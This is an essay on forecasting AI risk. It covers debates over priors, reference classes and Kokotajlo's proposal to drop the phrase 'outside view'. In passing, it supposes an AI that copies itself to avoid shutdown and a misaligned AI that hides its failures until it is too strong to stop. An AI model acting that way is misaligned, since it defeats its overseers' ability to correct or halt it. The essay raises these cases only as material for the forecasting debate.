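The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord disagreed in 2019 about a still more general prior. MacAskill asked whether people now live at the most influential time in history, meaning roughly the time when extra resources could do the most for the long-run future. He argued for starting with a very low probability, because only one time can be the most influential and there may be an enormous number of others. If humanity lasts a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in a million. He doubted that the arguments about AI and other risks were reliable enough to overcome such a low prior.

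Ord replied that treating all centuries alike was a mistake. Some events that would settle the long-run future, such as extinction, can happen only once. Their probability should therefore fall as one looks further ahead, which leaves more of it for the early centuries, including this one. If such an event has an unknown but constant chance per century, Laplace's rule gives about 0.05% for the next century, after the 2,000 or so centuries of *Homo sapiens* without one. Counting only the hundred centuries since farming began gives about 1%.

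The two men were not forecasting quite the same thing, since a century could be the most influential without containing the decisive event. But the choice of prior has a large effect on the conclusion. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises a prior of 1 in a million to 0.01%, 0.05% to about 5%, and 1% to about 50%. All three priors could seem modest about one's own era. Ord's argument for preferring a declining prior doesn't mention AI, so people can assess it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. However, it doesn't settle whether to start counting from the first humans or the first farmers.

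### Humility on both sides

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander argues that uncertainty by itself does not favour safety, so a low prior does not follow from not knowing, even if it can seem to. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Having no idea what will happen would not lead anyone to conclude that the ship is harmless.

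He considers someone who lists a hundred possible outcomes, such as that the aliens are scientists, are missionaries, are long dead, or want to buy uranium. In only one of them do the aliens kill everyone, so the person puts the risk at 1%, and could get it below half a percent by inventing more stories. The method fails because the stories are not equally likely or equally specific. He also rejects the rule that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. He accuses doctors of following this rule early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they said there was no evidence of spread between humans.

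Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to give a statement a probability of 50%. The rule has the same problem as van Fraassen's cube factory, because the probability depends on how the options are described. Treating the options as equally likely gives extinction a probability of one half if they are that AI kills everyone or doesn't, but one third if they are that AI kills everyone, takes control but spares people, or does neither. Total ignorance therefore doesn't justify a high estimate or a low one. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule for AI, where he put the risk of extinction at 33% after thinking about the arguments.

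Beckstead noticed that people who say they are suspending judgment about whether anyone can improve the distant future tend to act as though the expected effect were almost exactly zero, which is a strong and precise claim. A forecaster who says that nobody can know the risk from AI, and then plans as if there were none, does the same. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid part of this criticism because they base their defense of inaction on a principle about state power, not on a low probability of harm.

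So either side can claim to be humble. A sceptic can say that 1% defers to history, and a worried person can answer that it means being 99% confident about something nobody has ever seen. It is more useful to ask how readily the forecaster would revise the number. Virtual successes measure this, because the more of them a forecaster assumes, the less the number falls after each failure. In an example from Epoch AI, two people both start with a 1/100 chance of AGI in the next year. After a hundred years without AGI, the one with a single virtual success has dropped to 1/200, while the one with ten has dropped only to 1/110.

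People can also come to treat a base rate as a fixed answer without intending to. *Rock is Strong*, a reply to another of Alexander's essays, describes a security guard at a dull building who checks every noise and always finds it was the wind. Eventually, he may stop checking. Suppose robbers come on one noisy night in 3,650. If he then hears breaking glass, and that sound is a thousand times more likely with robbers than with wind, the chance of a robbery is about 21%, so he should check even though the low base rate was correct.

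### Yudkowsky against modesty

Yudkowsky objects to starting with the outside view at all when the case is new. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he called his preferred causal reasoning the "weak inside view." A forecaster using it draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the evidence strongly favors one side. For example, the forecaster might conclude that a self-improving AI would become very powerful without predicting when.

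Arguing from a causal story without giving a probability is modest in its own way, because it gives up precision. But anyone deciding how much to spend on safety needs at least a rough probability, and to get one they must combine the story's conclusion with a prior from somewhere. A causal story also doesn't show how often similar stories have been wrong.

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky extended the objection to what he calls modest epistemology, the policy of distrusting one's own reasoning whenever respectable people disagree. He thinks this policy makes people throw away good evidence. People who follow it ask how often those who believe they have outsmarted the experts are right, but the answer depends on whether the reference class includes cranks, successful investors or both. He has also argued that people who are awake have no reason to doubt that they are awake just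 because dreamers fail to notice they are dreaming. Applied to Karnofsky's drunk man, the same argument implies that a sober person needn't reason as though drunk.

The comparison with dreams is convincing only for people who can tell which state they are in. GiveWell's essay concedes that the analogy with a drunk man gets weaker the more rational a person is, but adds that people easily overrate their own rationality. Beckstead claims that most individuals do worse than common sense on hard questions, though he doesn't claim that common sense is usually right about them. A person who departs from it therefore needs evidence that his own judgment is reliable, as well as evidence that others err. A good record on similar questions would be enough, but nobody has one for superhuman AI.

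Part of the dispute concerns whether rational people may start from different priors. Hanson has argued that they should update on how they came to have their priors, which would push them towards a common one. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the shared prior a major crux of some arguments for modesty and says that Hanson's argument is not clearly right. If the argument fails, two people can be equally rational and still disagree widely, and neither can insist that the other start from his base rate.

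### When the prior is more than an assumption

A humility prior is easy to defend against the charge of dependence because it is openly a starting judgment that later evidence can overturn. It is not redundant if evidence can change it and the forecaster reports the results under several priors. The next table reports such results for extinction, using priors from the comparison of dangerous inventions.

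| Prior | Evidence 10 times likelier if AI is safe | Evidence 10 times likelier if AI is deadly | Evidence 100 times likelier if AI is deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.47% | 32% | 83% |
| 0.62% | 0.062% | 5.8% | 38% |
| 0.093% | 0.0093% | 0.92% | 8.5% |

Comparing the results shows which conclusions depend on the choice of prior. If the evidence favours danger by ten to one, the risk is at least about 0.9% on all three priors, which may be enough to justify spending money on safety. Even if the evidence favours danger by a hundred to one, the three priors do not all make extinction more likely than not. Publishing only one row would hide this, and would let a forecaster choose the row that gives the answer they want.

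The likelihood ratios need as much care as the priors. A forecaster who waits to see a result before deciding how strong the evidence is can keep any prior by calling each new finding weak. One way to prevent this is to state the ratios beforehand. Participants in the 2023 study did this in effect when they said how their forecasts would change if an AI proved able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their answers also show whether they were treating their estimates as priors to revise or as settled conclusions. The sceptic who would have moved only from 0.1% to 0.12% after an AI deployed its own improved software gave that event a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

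## The proposal to stop saying "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks forecasters should stop saying "outside view" because the phrase covers so many methods. For example, people call a humility prior an outside view whether it comes from a count of past cases or from a hunch. His proposal doesn't defend any particular outside view, but it matters to the charge of circularity because nobody can judge how a forecaster chose a reference class without knowing whether they used one and what it was.

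### One phrase for many methods

Kokotajlo (2021) begins *Taboo “Outside View”* by recalling someone telling him that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI past human abilities) must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

He says the phrase originally meant reference class forecasting, both in Kahneman and Lovallo's paper and in Tetlock's book on superforecasters. From a hazy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people, he lists other things they call an outside view:

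- Extrapolating a trend, such as the growth of world output.
- Averaging the results of several methods, with weights chosen by intuition.
- Correcting for a bias, for instance by moving a forecast of AGI later because one's friends are excited about AI.
- Deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts or a market.
- Distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction, which he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic.
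- Starting from a low prior, even one that comes from raw intuition.

His list for "inside view" is just as mixed, ranging from detailed models of how AI works to trust in a few admired people. Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both lists. Trend extrapolation is too, in effect, because people call it an outside view until the forecaster defends the choice of trend, and then they call it an inside view. If the labels shift like this, no forecaster can answer the charge of circularity. Forecasters who give no reason for choosing a reference class look arbitrary, and if they do give one, critics can say the forecast was an inside view all along.

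Researchers have evidence that using reference classes improves some forecasts. Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people extend the resulting approval to methods that the evidence doesn't cover. For example, someone may say they are shifting an estimate to correct for a bias "in accordance with the outside view", but choose the size of the shift by intuition and not ask whether other biases push the opposite way. The original lesson was to correct biases by looking at a reference class.

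He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involve a reference class. The charge of circularity is about how forecasters choose a reference class, so if he is even roughly right, the charge doesn't apply to most of what people call outside views. Some of those, such as an intuitive prior, face the simpler objection that no record of past cases supports them.

Kokotajlo also rejects a common recipe, in which a forecaster makes an outside-view estimate, makes an inside-view one too if they feel expert enough, and weights the two by intuition. He says Tetlock never recommended this. In the comments he guessed that the recipe beats pure intuition only because it makes people think longer, and that dividing forecasting methods into any other two groups would work as well. One reader defended the division because it lets non-experts give the outside view more weight. Kokotajlo replied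 that non-experts could get more specific advice, such as to defer more, trust their own models less, and rely more on reference classes only when they have good ones.

### A vague sentence rewritten

Kokotajlo would let forecasters keep all these methods, even the distrust of strange claims, but he wants them to name the one they are using. His replacement terms include reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, deference, bias correction, model, subject-matter expertise, intuition and wild guess. An "independent impression" is what a person would believe without deferring to anyone. An "analogy" is like a reference class but with fewer cases and looser similarities, as when someone is torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. He also wants people who say "on priors" to add whether the prior comes from a reference class, a model or intuition.

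The proposal can be tested on a sentence from a recent dispute. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the chances of five steps to estimate a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He wrote that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them, in a passage that *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (January 2026) quotes and criticizes.

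At one step, he gives a 60% chance that people would catch a misaligned AI doing something alarming and shut it down in time. The table shows what "on the outside view, they might well shut it down" could mean. The counts in the first row are invented.

| Method | The sentence rewritten | What a listener can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | "Governments halted 12 of 20 dangerous technologies after a near-disaster." | The list, the count, and whether AI would give a similar warning |
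| Deference | "Most of the AI researchers in a survey expect a shutdown." | Who answered the survey, and what it asked |
| Distrust of strange claims | "An AI that hides its plans sounds like science fiction." | How often claims that sounded this strange turned out false |
| Intuition | "60% is my guess." | Only how good the speaker's other guesses have been |

Only the first row contains a reference class, and writing it out reveals the assumption that AI systems, like the 20 technologies, don't try to hide their failures. A reactor, for example, doesn't try to hide a leak. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI would behave well until it was too strong to stop will say that the 20 technologies are the wrong comparison. That person and someone who defends the comparison can then argue about whether AI systems conceal their failures, which they can investigate by testing AI systems.

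The rewritten sentence also lets readers check whether the record contributes anything. Here the record isn't redundant, because a careful count could surprise the forecaster. If the count found that governments had halted only 4 of the 20 technologies, the chance of a shutdown would fall from 60% to 20%, and the blogger's estimate of catastrophe would double to 5.2%.

Naming the reference class lets a listener propose others and ask why the speaker left them out, but it doesn't show whether the speaker looked up the rate first and chose the class for its answer. Kokotajlo's proposal therefore makes the charge of circularity easier to test but doesn't settle it.

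The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog depends partly on what he meant. His critic says that dividing the future into specific steps is already an inside view, so nobody can then use "outside view" methods, "whatever that means", to judge each step. The critic imagines someone who assigns a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years because 99% feels like a reasonable outside view. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

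This is a good objection to moderate-sounding guesses, since the number of steps then largely determines the answer, but not to base rates, because Tetlock himself routinely splits a question into parts and looks for a base rate for each. Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons for his figures at individual steps, and by "outside view" he may have meant only that the steps are open to doubt. His critic would have known which of these claims to attack if Bentham's Bulldog had used a more specific phrase.

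### Yudkowsky's prediction and Kokotajlo's answer

Yudkowsky predicted in the comments that anyone who stopped saying "outside view" would start calling their method "reference class forecasting". He thought people liked "outside view" because it let them pick a class that gave the answer they wanted, claim to be doing what superforecasters do, and shift the burden of proof to anyone who disagreed. He expected the new phrase to work just as well for this, so he wanted his similarity rule to separate reference classes from analogies.

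Kokotajlo added "analogy" to his list in response. He still expected the change of words to help, because the phrase "reference class" invites a listener to ask which class the speaker means and why it is the best one, whereas "outside view" sounds complete without those details.

At least one comment probably shows the relabelling that Yudkowsky predicted. A commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* says that without detailed reasoning about scenarios, an estimate of the risk is basically a guess, and "if it's a guess, the base rate is key". The commenter's own long-range figure of about 50% depends mainly on this "base rate", which seems to be a starting assumption rather than a count of cases. One example can't show how common the habit is, but it does show that people can use a technical term as loosely as the one it replaces. Still, a listener who hears "base rate"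 can ask the obvious question of what it is a rate of.

The commenter who had told Yudkowsky that good and bad reference classes differ only in degree doubted that anyone could police the vocabulary for long, because technical phrases usually broaden with use. The commenter thought new terms might delay the problem by only a few years. Kokotajlo agreed that policing a word is hard, and said this was why he preferred to drop "outside view" rather than restore its original meaning.

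### "An outside view"

Garfinkel, another critic, thought the problem was mostly the word "the". His essay *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) argued that dictatorship is more likely than not to become the normal form of government again. A reader, Michael Aird, suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Garfinkel admitted that he had used "the" in the essay and had arguably relied too heavily on one way of defining the reference class. In his comments on Kokotajlo's post, he said he would be happy if people dropped "the" and kept "outside view".

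Luke Muehlhauser had proposed the same change in 2013, in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. He argued that the phrase "the outside view" favors one reference class and so encourages overconfidence in its forecast. He added that the phrase can end a conversation, whereas talking about several outside views leads people to discuss what each implies and how much weight it deserves. He cited research on gender-neutral wording as evidence that small changes in language can improve thinking. A reader who returned to the essay years later had not checked this research but suspected it would not hold up. The same reader reported finding similar changes in wording helpful in daily life.

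Mathematicians provide a closer parallel. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay pointed out that they say "an algebraic closure" of the rational numbers, never "the", which reminds them that they have made a choice that may not be obvious.

Saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" acknowledges that other reference classes exist, and it takes no effort. But a listener who hears "an outside view suggests that AI is safe" still can't tell which class the speaker used, or whether there was one. This makes it the weaker remedy for anyone who wants to test a forecast for circularity.

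Garfinkel didn't think the term often confused listeners. In his experience, people who mention an outside view usually make their meaning clear by pointing to a trend or a survey, and he didn't mind asking when they don't. He also thought most of the items on Kokotajlo's list belonged together. He defined an outside view as statistical or reference-class reasoning, which makes little use of deduction or of causal models of the subject. Even distrust of strange claims fits this definition. A reader can dismiss a claim on a random flyer that the government is hoarding a quantum cure for cancer, because nearly all weird claims on random flyers are false. Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock had not studied reference classes like that one, and Garfinkel agreed that tournament forecasters almost never use it.

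Garfinkel's best example was the argument that AI became roughly as intelligent as an insect when computers became roughly as powerful as an insect's brain, so human-level AI might arrive once computers matched the human brain. Garfinkel compared this with earlier occasions when clever people had formed the same impression. Nick Bostrom had written that computers of the 1970s achieved approximately insect-level intelligence, and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks had made similar comparisons by the 1990s. These cases suggested that the impression is easy to form and isn't very informative.

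A commenter who went through the cases objected that Bostrom had probably meant "insect-level" as a joke for "pretty dumb". Garfinkel accepted that this was possible, and added that the earlier cases count for less the more rigorously someone tests the new comparison. Calling his argument an outside view throughout did no harm, because he had named the members of his reference class and a critic could examine them. This supports Garfinkel's view that the phrase is harmless when the speaker adds the details, and Kokotajlo's view that the argument depends on the details.

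### Whether the slogan helps

LessWrong's users voted *Taboo “Outside View”* sixteenth among the posts of 2021, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. But one reviewer, Alex Altair, thought the post had done harm. He wrote that "taboo the outside view" had become a slogan and that, as he remembered, using it had not usually been good for the conversation.

Altair considered many of the listed uses legitimate and thought the concept had often helped him reach accurate beliefs. He argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but nobody wants to abolish those words. On LessWrong, tabooing a word originally meant setting it aside only temporarily, to remember why one had formed the concept. He would have advised people only to consider saying something more specific and to ask others what they mean.

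Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by the stronger version. He said the disagreement was about what happens in practice. Some people had told him the slogan helped, Altair now reported the opposite, and he thought a poll might settle it. He also asked for examples of the harm. Another reader, who had never seen anyone use the slogan, asked when it would be better to say "outside view" than something more specific.

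One of Kokotajlo's attempts to apply the advice went badly. When a researcher gave his "inside view" of a question, Kokotajlo asked him to say "real reason" instead. The researcher replied that the two phrases meant different things to him, and that he had understood "inside view" to cover any method except reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo wrote that he regretted saying anything. The exchange supports his claim that people understand the terms differently, but it also supports Altair's complaint that correcting their usage can derail a discussion.

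A different reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's forecast from growth modes an outside view overstated the strength of his reasoning, but kept using both terms. This reviewer used "outside view" to mean looking for patterns and "inside view" to mean looking for mechanisms, without implying that either method is good or supported by science. Used this way, the terms are useful for describing what kind of argument someone is making, but not for judging whether it is circular, since a forecaster may choose a pattern for the answer it gives as easily as they may choose a mechanism.

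The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. Kokotajlo's lists, his 20% estimate, and Garfinkel's and Altair's reports to the contrary all come from memory. The vote shows that readers valued the post but doesn't show that its estimate is right. Someone could test the estimate by drawing 100 uses of the phrase at random from a forum and having two people sort them independently. If 20 of them involved a reference class, the forum's true share would probably lie between about 12% and 28%. That would be precise enough to distinguish Kokotajlo's impression from Garfinkel's, though it would not show whether banning the phrase improves forecasts.

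### Use of the phrase in 2025 and 2026

Writers on AI still use the phrase "outside view". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it and names its reference class, and Forecast-Dojo (2026) uses it in its instructions to language models. The EA Forum still has a topic called "outside view", defines it as reference class forecasting, and notes that some people want to avoid the phrase.

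At least six posts and comments from April 2025 to June 2026 link to Kokotajlo's post, including an update of the AI Futures timelines model and the reply to Bentham's Bulldog. People also still use "outside view" in looser senses. *In partial defence of p(doom)* mentions "weird outside-view cascades", apparently meaning that people adjust their estimates of the risk to match one another's.

The same ambiguity caused a misunderstanding in June 2026, in the comments on a post against the habit of trading such estimates. A participant in the 2022 persuasion tournament complained that the post treated an outside view as an average of other people's opinions. He said his own outside view came from judging how relevant various reference classes were, such as humans meeting Neanderthals, the first governments that tried to train a standing army not to stage a coup, and the damage done by people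 who resembled certain present-day leaders. The post's author admitted to having been a bit sloppy.

Once the participant had named his reference classes, readers could see that he was comparing AI to a rival species, an armed servant that might rebel, and a tool for ambitious people. They could object to any of these comparisons, for instance because soldiers have human motives and an AI may not. But they still couldn't tell whether he would have chosen the same classes if the history of armies and Neanderthals had been more reassuring.
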